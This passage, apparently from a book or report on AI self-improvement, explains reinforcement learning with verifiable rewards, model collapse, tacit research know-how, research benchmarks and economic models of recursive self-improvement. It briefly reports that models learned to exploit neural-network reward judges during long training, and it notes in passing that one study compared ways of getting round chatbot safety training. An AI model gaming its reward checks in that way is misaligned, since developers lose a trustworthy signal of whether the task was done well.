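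Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument with Hanson. DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and built a stronger player with a simpler design, whereas Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge to slow any one project down. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

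Yudkowsky anticipated that a defender of Hanson's view might object that Go is a closed system, while the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn by thinking and that people have gathered over centuries. He replied that this defence also has to assume that AI could not absorb those facts quickly, and he wanted people to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

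Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected a system as broad as the whole economy to need the same complexity. He therefore considered AlphaGo Zero, a narrow program that relied mainly on one tool, weak evidence about broad systems. He thought better evidence would come from broad systems themselves, once someone had built them.

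Language models count against Hanson's expectation that broad systems would be complex, since one training objective gave them skills in hundreds of fields. But they learned those skills from human writing, which supports his emphasis on content. AlphaGo Zero had done without human knowledge, but in a field where the rules were enough to replace it. Yudkowsky was right that machines could absorb written content quickly, and this turned out to matter more for general ability than learning without human knowledge.

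### Training a language model on verifiable rewards

Developers then combined the two methods. They pretrain a model on human text, then let it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains a widely used version. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. A program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. The score of each attempt is

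A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose one of four attempts is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct attempt and 0.0625 for each of the others. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The correct attempt scores 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

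| Correct attempts out of four | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for the others, in proportion to the scores. A rare success therefore raises the probabilities more than a common one. Limits on how far the probabilities can move keep a single batch from changing the model too much. Only the result is checked, so a correct attempt that includes a pointless step makes that step more likely too. The method relies on these effects averaging out.

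DeepSeek applied this method to a model straight after pretraining, with no training on worked solutions in between, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of doing so at this stage.

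Turing had pointed out that rewards and punishments convey little information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If each check supplied one bit, the checks together supplied less than a megabyte, while pretraining had used 14.8 trillion tokens. The checks could hardly have taught the model many facts, but they could strengthen useful ways of reasoning that pretraining had made possible. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of the model's success to pretraining, noting that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. That text also contained answers that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted on the web.

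People also supplied the questions, their answers and the tests. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the company added thousands of more readable examples to train the finished product, DeepSeek-R1.

### Problems that the model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote the problems as well as solving them. In some, it was given a short Python program and had to work out the output for a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output. In others, it had to write a short program that fitted several examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code made it possible to reject faulty problems and check the answers without a person.

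A model that sets its own problems could make them all trivial. Zhao and colleagues therefore also rewarded the model for each problem it set. The reward was generally the share of its own attempts that failed, so a problem it solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75, and one it solved in six earned 0.25. Problems it always or never solved earned nothing.

The process started from a single program that returned whatever it received. For a model with 7 billion weights, already pretrained on a lot of code, the average score on standard mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although the process used only code. Its score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent. The average of the two scores was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Several models trained on human mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics,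 the best reaching 45.8 per cent.

Eurisko's attempts to improve itself produced a heuristic that got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries. A model cannot get credit for a wrong output in this way if a separate program runs the code. But people chose the three kinds of problem and allowed only programs that give the same output every time. Larger models gained more (5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights), which suggests that the method depends heavily on what the model has already learned in pretraining.

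### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Some of the same researchers doubted that such training adds new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

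For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on one to 90 per cent but, as a side effect, lowers the other to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

The base models might just have guessed the right answers, so Yue and colleagues read their reasoning on the hardest problems. On one test, the base model got the right answer to 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's output did widen that range.

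Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace part of the problem to the scoring formula. A model gets only zeros on the problems it always fails, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. They had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the model's ability, trained the model on those solutions, and then returned to ordinary training. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary training alone had lowered it by half a point. A few worked solutions can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, but these came from a stronger model, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account.

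*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives a more direct counterexample. A model that could process images never solved a maze with two or more turns, even in 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10 per cent of mazes with two turns.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the explanation that training improves simple skills until the model can join them into longer solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem 12 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but its ability to solve the whole problem is, in practice, new.

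*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. Later evidence is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the outcome depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do, which fits the scoring formula.

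### Training on unchecked output

A model can also produce far more text than people can, but using that text to make up for a shortage of training data can make later models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

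Rare things disappear first. If a model writes a word once in every thousand words on average, a sample of a thousand words will miss it 37 per cent of the time. A new model trained only on a sample without the word will never learn it and cannot pass it on. Over many generations of models, the text becomes less varied and errors build up.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away their old data. In the simplest case they analysed, replacing the data each time adds one unit of error per generation, so the error reaches ten units after ten generations. If each generation's output is added to the real data and all earlier output, the error never exceeds

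1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 units.

The original data keep each new model closer to the truth, and each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The same difference appeared in experiments with small language models and image generators.

Keeping the real data prevents collapse but does not by itself produce any gain; in that calculation, the error still ends up above its starting value of one unit. Synthetic data help when something else adds information, such as the filter that made GPT-3's commonsense entries better than the human-written ones. They can also help a model make better use of the text it already has. Yang found that a model could improve its own pretraining by generating new text from a fixed stock of human text, without help from a stronger model.

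Models can outperform all of their human sources just by imitating them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on text from 100 simulated experts, each right about only a fifth of the facts in an invented world. The model got over 80 per cent of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. For each fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were spread across many different wrong answers.

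Experts also tend to write about what they know best, so a model can learn law from lawyers and medicine from doctors. It can then combine a fact that only one expert knows with a fact that only another knows. But if all the experts share a mistake, the model will learn it too. To discover the mistake, it has to test the claim against something other than what people have written.

### Why checking has to be easier than producing

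Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. A model that finds such factors once in a hundred attempts can therefore make a hundred attempts, keep the one that passes and train on it. Without the check, it would also train on the 99 wrong answers.

The check also has to be strict enough for the problem. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt, but also some of the wrong ones:

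| Attempts that are correct | Wrong attempts that pass | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99% |

A check that works well on easy problems can fail on hard ones, because many more of the attempts are wrong and so more wrong ones get through. If a check passes wrong attempts as readily as correct ones, the accepted attempts are no better than the rest, and the loop produces no improvement. This happens when a model judges its own answers and makes the same mistakes in judging as in answering, much as NELL's components agreed about "persistent cookies".

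Training also amplifies the effects of a weak check, because it reinforces whatever passes. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. Checking the final answer by calculation gives models less to exploit.

### The proofs of October and November 2026

Mathematical proofs suit this method very well. A proof may take decades to find, but once someone has written it in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, the checker can confirm every step automatically. Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another hundred million by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.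 Olympiad problems already have known answers, though, so that success did not extend human knowledge.

OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns the concentration of waves and had been open since 1991. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed within a day. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems, along with a Lean version. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, as calling the construction in the proof completely new.

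Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes another proof, which shows that the work of multiplying two large n × n tables of numbers grows as n^2.25. Many specialists had expected n². The result is especially good evidence that the system did more than repeat its sources, since a model that had only absorbed expert opinion would have favoured n².

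In Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph, all these results lie beyond the line F, the frontier of human knowledge. They make it harder to argue that models can only retrieve what people have written. They don't settle the dispute over Yue and colleagues' findings, because a new construction can be made of many familiar steps, and because the proofs don't show how much came from training on checked results and how much from a long search while the model was solving the problem.

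Mathematicians had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Lean also accepts any theorem with a valid proof, whether it is important or dull. AM, by contrast, had many rules for judging what was interesting but no way to prove anything.

### Where no automatic check exists

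DeepSeek had no reliable check for qualities such as good writing, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another of its models. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage, because the model learned to exploit it when trained for longer. The final stage raised the score on one test of how well the model answers people's requests from 62 to 88 per cent. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps on tasks such as mathematics, where answers could be checked automatically.

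Silver and Sutton think experience can replace much of this human judgement. They argue that if an expert decides in advance which answers are good, the system cannot discover a better one that the expert fails to appreciate. A model trained on the expert opinion of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and agreeing with its teachers would not have corrected it. They therefore want rewards to come from what happens in the world. A health assistant could learn from users' sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. Users would report whether they were satisfied, and the system would use these reports to adjust which measurements it relied on, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

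Measurements of this kind exist for far more tasks than formal proofs do, but it is easier to score well on them without doing the task well. A tutor can raise exam results by drilling likely questions, and a user may be pleased with advice that does harm years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, writing in November 2026, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

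Results from the world can also take a long time to arrive, however fast the computer is. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second. If each user takes three months to show whether a change of diet has worked, a health assistant with 10,000 users would get 40,000 results a year, as many as AlphaGo Zero got in 35 minutes.

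## Research know-how that is not written down

To improve AI, an AI system must know how to do AI research, and researchers learn much of that from one another instead of from published papers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". Feigenbaum's experts also had trouble putting what they knew into words when knowledge engineers interviewed them.

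One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers in the direction of the fall. For a given lean, the curvature needed to restore balance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts it to a quarter. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics by following British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser developed at a Canadian defence laboratory. The design was fairly simple and articles about it were available, but no laboratory in his study got a laser working from the articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built one. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and some laboratories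 failed even with an experienced builder's help.

Part of the trouble was rivalry, since some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. The builders also didn't know everything that mattered. In later accounts, Collins explained that one electrical lead had to be short. Teams that copied a working laser's layout made it short without realising that its length was important. Once physicists understood the reason, anyone could write it down in a sentence.

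In 2001 Collins described a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after a push. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat it, partly because they lacked know-how that the Russians had not put in their papers.

### What AI researchers know

Training a large network also involves skills that papers seldom describe. One exception is the logbook Meta published in 2022, kept by the engineers who trained its model OPT-175B. Hardware faults forced them to restart training at least 35 times in two months. When the loss rose sharply instead of falling, they returned to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the network's weights. They learned to choose a copy saved before certain internal numbers began to look abnormal.

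Google's engineers saw about 20 such spikes while training PaLM, also in 2022. Restarting from about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the next few hundred batches of data reliably fixed the problem, but the engineers did not have a full explanation for the spikes. The skipped batches were not simply faulty, because training on them from a different starting point produced no spike.

Researchers also learn which published results to ignore. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed improvements to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Most did not noticeably help, and many of those that did were either small changes or had been developed in the same code that Narang's team used. A model trained on the original papers is trained mostly on favourable reports,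 because researchers seldom publish their failures to repeat a result.

Companies keep some methods secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left out the model's size, its data and its training method. According to Arize, a company that sells AI software, the big developers regularly published their methods until about that time, then stopped. Arize describes Microsoft's 109-page report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as a break with this trend. Secrecy also affects outside assessments. Salvaggio recounts that when the evaluator METR estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report because it might help competitors.

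Finally, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth the computing time. Suppose one idea in twenty works. A laboratory that picks ideas at random needs twenty runs on average to find a good one, while a researcher whose picks work one time in ten needs ten. Good judgement halves the computing cost in this case, which matters far more when a run costs millions of dollars than when it costs a few.

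These examples involve different obstacles, and an AI agent could overcome them in different ways:

| Kind of know-how | Example | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten but sayable | A data file has a fault that everyone on the team knows about | Someone to tell it or leave a note |
| Hard to put into words | A sense that a training run is going wrong | Many past cases with their outcomes, or practice |
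| Written but private | A company's training recipe | Access to the company's records |
| Not yet known to anyone | Whether a new method still works in a much larger model | Experiments |

### Replicating published research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a rough equivalent of Collins's study for AI agents. Agents receive 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and must reproduce the results from scratch, without looking at the original code. The benchmark then runs the agent's program on a fresh computer, and a language model grades it against a rubric.

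An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements. Some are met if the code for a step looks correct, others if it ran, and others if the results match the paper. Each requirement has a weight, so an agent can get partial credit.

The best agent in the main comparison, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent. The researchers also recruited people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning to attempt three of the papers. Their best attempts scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent on the same papers. The model was ahead at first, but the people kept making progress and overtook it after about a day. The agents' final programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of the 12 hours allowed, so many probably did not attempt the longer experiments.

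PaperBench is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it may seem, because each agent also received a list of clarifications from the paper's authors. Starace and colleagues added these lists to cover details that the papers had left unclear. In Collins's terms, the agents had already had some contact with the builders. The need for such lists is evidence that well-regarded papers leave out things a replicator needs. The scores are also old. Togelius (2026) writes in *Advice for young researchers* that by November 2026 an agent could take a research idea and return a finished paper. He finds such papers in his field, AI for games and creativity, fairly solid but boring, at about the level once considered respectable for a doctoral student's first paper.

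Some makers of AI tools for biology publish only part of their method, to protect its commercial value or to prevent misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). For *ReproBAIT* (2026), the institute and the research group SecureBio gave coding agents limited details of such tools and had the agents build and train their own versions without internet access. Agents reproduced selected functions well, but none clearly reproduced the most complex tool. Some agents also seemed to remember the tools from their training data, though the tests could not show how much this helped. Withholding part of a method therefore protects it less than it used to, especially if the method is simple.

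### Problems from inside a laboratory

OpenAI built a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A from 20 problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day, such as an unexplained fall in a model's performance. The model being tested received the code and records from the time and had to find the cause. GPT-5 solved about 2 per cent of the problems in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved about 8 per cent that November.

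OpenAI retired this test in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, because a review had found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions. The low scores, which had seemed to show that models lacked the know-how of OpenAI's staff, therefore partly reflected faults in the test. Newer models have no comparable score.

Its replacement tests models on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to notice misbehaviour or a badly designed training environment without a hint about what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05 per cent, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This score can't be compared with the earlier 8 per cent, because the problems are different and probably easier. But a model that fixes most of these bugs evidently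 needs little instruction in how the laboratory's code works.

In September 2026 that score was still below the level OpenAI associates with "High" capability in self-improvement. OpenAI defines "High" roughly as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. By 19 November, it had given its first "High" rating, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Debugging is only part of a researcher's work, though. When it begins, the bug already exists and somebody has decided that the experiment is worth saving, and success is fairly easy to recognise.

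### Research taste

Researchers use the word "taste" for skill at judging, before the results are in, which questions and methods are worth pursuing. This knowledge is hard to put into words, but experiments have measured it in several ways.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), tested whether human experts and an AI system could predict which of two research ideas would do better. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and hid the results. On ideas about language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A system based on GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up related papers, was right 64.4 per cent of the time. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, from several fields, it was right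 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's o3, which had the same tool but not that training, did no better than chance. The useful information therefore came mostly from past outcomes, as in the soybean experiments. Wen's system was less accurate, at 63.6 per cent, on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a laboratory has to judge. The experts may do better in their own specialities, where they know the people and the code involved.

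Chenglei Si and colleagues tested whether experts' judgements of research ideas hold up once the ideas are carried out. In a 2024 study, researchers had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea, chosen at random from the two sources. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, which eliminated the model's lead. The model had been good at proposing ideas that looked promising, and the experts who read the proposals had not detected that the ideas were weaker than they looked.

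Both results make newer tests that measure agreement with experts harder to interpret. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals on which they had strong opinions. Human researchers agree with the test's answers about 77 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may not have been much better than guessing.

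Baig and colleagues chose agreement as their measure because much safety research can't be checked automatically. The 17-point gap shows that the model had not learned these researchers' preferences. But nobody carried out the proposals, and researchers who agree with one another can still be wrong about which project will succeed, so the gap doesn't show that following those preferences would produce better research.

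In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a study in political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a claim from a broader analysis that AI's taste in experiments now exceeds that of human experts, after doubling every three months since December 2025. That claim is compatible with their own result if it is about choosing the next experiment, which can draw on results so far, and not about choosing a whole research question.

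### Why know-how might slow automated research

In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about automating their work. They expected most of the automation over the next five years to come in engineering (writing and debugging code), and thought that planning research and forming hypotheses would be harder to automate. The prediction about engineering has largely come true. Anthropic stated in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its programs, as Salvaggio notes. The prediction about planning and hypotheses still has some support, since people were making the main research decisions when the AI Security Institute described the field in November 2026.

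Lambert, who trains language models, explains why those decisions could be hard to automate. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as the error on a test set, but he thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage after pretraining, he says over 90 per cent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. Someone has to judge whether a small gain on one test is worth a small loss on three others, and there is no formula for deciding this in advance.

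OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and other models a small pretrained model, a single graphics processor and five hours to improve the small model's score on a chosen test. Sol did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI found that the models often fell back on a few strategies and could not reliably devise a full recipe for different models and goals. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes focused too narrowly on the test, which made the final result worse.

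Agents have also had trouble recognising a dead end. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents tackled research questions from papers submitted to a major conference but not yet published, so they could not have read the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they used feedback poorly and did not start again when an approach had clearly failed.

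Togelius thinks that people learn such judgement as apprentices to experienced researchers, and that a student's supervisor and group matter much more than the university's prestige. He expects understanding to become more important as agents do more of the work, because someone has to guide them. His view of apprenticeship fits Collins's finding that contact mattered more than documents. But people need apprenticeships partly because they can watch only a few projects in a career, while an agent might learn from records of thousands.

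The fact that people still make the main decisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company may keep people in charge for safety or to avoid mistakes with expensive hardware, even if a model could choose almost as well. A fair test would let models choose some of a laboratory's experiments and people choose others, give both the same computing budget, and compare the results.

### Learning from a laboratory's own records

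One way around the problem is to give models a laboratory's code, internal messages and experiment logs, either as training data or as records they can search while they work. Those records already contain most private methods and many of the things that researchers know but don't publish. For example, researchers tell colleagues in chat messages that a dataset is faulty or that a result did not hold up.

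The best public evidence comes from software engineering. In 2023 Google described DIDACT, a set of models trained on records of how its engineers work, including their edits, the errors they met and reviewers' comments on their code. One model learned to make the changes reviewers asked for. Google reported that engineers were using its suggestions to deal with about 7.5 per cent of all reviewers' comments. The model could not have learned to make these changes from finished code alone, because finished code does not show what was wrong with the earlier version.

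OpenAI's debugging test provides some evidence for research itself, since its tasks often require searching through large amounts of code and experimental records. GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. According to The Decoder, the prompt covered matters such as the training settings, the choice of processors and how to check the run. An OpenAI researcher compared the job to work that a team of senior researchers might once have done. Much of the know-how was probably already in OpenAI's training programs, which people had adjusted over many earlier models.

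No developer has published a comparison of the same research agent with and without such records, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Records are also incomplete, since a log may show that a team stopped a run but not why, and people make many decisions in conversation. As agents do more of the work, however, they leave fuller records than people do, because almost every command, result and intermediate step is already in text.

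This makes secrecy less of an obstacle to a self-improvement loop inside a leading company. OpenAI's unpublished methods can slow down its competitors, but OpenAI can let its own models read them.

### Expanding a small collection

A laboratory's most useful note may exist in a single copy, which is seldom enough for a network to learn from. Yang and his colleagues address this problem by training on many rewritten versions of the text, a method they call synthetic continued pretraining.

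Their method, EntiGraph, first lists the people, things and ideas in a document. It then prompts the model to discuss how two or three of them are related, according to the document. Twenty items give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can produce many different texts. In the main experiment, they turned 265 articles and stories, with 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens. They further trained a model with 8 billion weights on this new text, then asked it questions about the originals without access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent, while training on the originals alone did not help.

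An experiment log could in principle go through the same process. For example, a model might compare two failed runs from different months and write out what they had in common. But the published test used questions about articles and stories, and knowing what a document contains is easier than judging which experiment to run next. The method also cannot recover anything missing from the log. If the model misunderstands a note, it may repeat the mistake in hundreds of versions.

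### Running the experiments

Experiments are the only way to get knowledge that nobody has yet, or that people have but can't explain. An agent that tries a thousand training settings may learn which ones fail without talking to the engineers who know this from experience.

Yang describes a system of this kind in the last part of his thesis. A language model proposes changes to a training method, a second program turns each proposal into code and runs it, and the results guide the next round of proposals. The related paper, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports two tests of at most ten rounds each. In one, the system reduced the time to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. In the other, it found a way of training a model on mathematics that reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.0 per cent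 for a standard method.

The ideas tended to stop improving early, though. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for ideas that worked. This improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on simple, safe changes. For example, ten ideas that each save one minute average 1 minute, while nine failures and one idea that saves eight minutes average 0.8 minutes. A laboratory would prefer the second set because it can keep the best idea and discard the rest, but training on average reward favours the first.

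In a similar OpenAI test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on one processor. The best human solution cuts training time by 72 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the task does not show whether a model could plan and run pretraining at the largest scale.

Large training runs are rare because each one occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months. An agent can repeat a 20-minute training run all day, but a method that helps in those short runs, or a fix for a spike in the loss, may fail in a model a thousand times larger. A company's engineers have seen only a limited number of large runs, and an agent can't practise on many more unless someone pays for them.

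## What this implies for self-improvement loops

The cost of large training runs is now one of the limits on how fast a self-improvement loop can go. In the earlier growth model, dK/dt = h + rK, people added h items of knowledge a year and the machine learned r more for each item it already had. Learning from text has since replaced most hand-coding, so h no longer depends on how fast people can enter knowledge. The self-learning rate r now depends on computing power, experiments and reliable checks. K is also no longer a good measure of what grows, because another fact about Peru doesn't help anyone build a better model. Better training methods do, so the loop now depends on AI research.

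Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop. They track the efficiency of training methods, A, which doubles when half the computing is enough to reach the same ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. A simplified version of their model is

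dA/dt = cA^E

Here c stands for people, chips and data, all held constant, and E is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when A rises by 1 per cent. If E is 1, this is the old self-learning term and growth is exponential. If the first doubling of A takes a year, the next four take:

| E | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years | 11.2 years |
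| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.35 years | 0.25 years | 2.8 years |

When E is above 1, progress speeds up even without extra staff or hardware. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It may not last, because E can fall as some input runs short.

E has two parts. First, past discoveries affect how hard new ones are to find, and in most industries they make it harder. Second, in AI, better methods produce more capable models, which then help to find better methods. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A raises the pace of discovery by 0.3 per cent directly and raises capability by 0.5 per cent. If each 1 per cent rise in capability adds 0.8 per cent to the pace, E is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, and the loop fades. If it adds 1.6 per cent, E is 1.1 and the loop accelerates. A machine that can design better machines starts an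 explosion only if the gains more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next ones, a condition Good left out of his 1965 argument.

### When one part of the work becomes instant

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 60 to write code, 30 to analyse results and 10 to wait for training runs. If AI makes the coding instant, the project takes 40 days, which is 2.5 times faster. If the analysis becomes instant too, the project still takes 10 days because of the training runs. That is ten times faster than the original, and better coding agents can't speed it up further.

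In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

With p at 0.9, the result is 5.3 when s is 10 and never exceeds 10 however large s becomes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A tenfold gain would still let a company make ten years of progress in one, but the pace would then not increase again until someone shortened the training runs. Knowledge acquisition has followed a similar course. Once pretraining had removed most of the work of encoding knowledge by hand, the supply of text and the cost of experiments became more important.

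The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If coding took almost no time, researchers might design smaller experiments or stop bad runs earlier, which would shorten the last 10 days too.

### Code at Anthropic

Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code, and the total amount of new code is growing. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer.

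Anthropic says that eightfold is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of only 1.8. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. In one standard formula, if code accounts for half of the value of research, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or 2.8. This reasoning holds only if the extra code is useful for research, and much of it could go into products or into tools that nobody would have bothered to write before.

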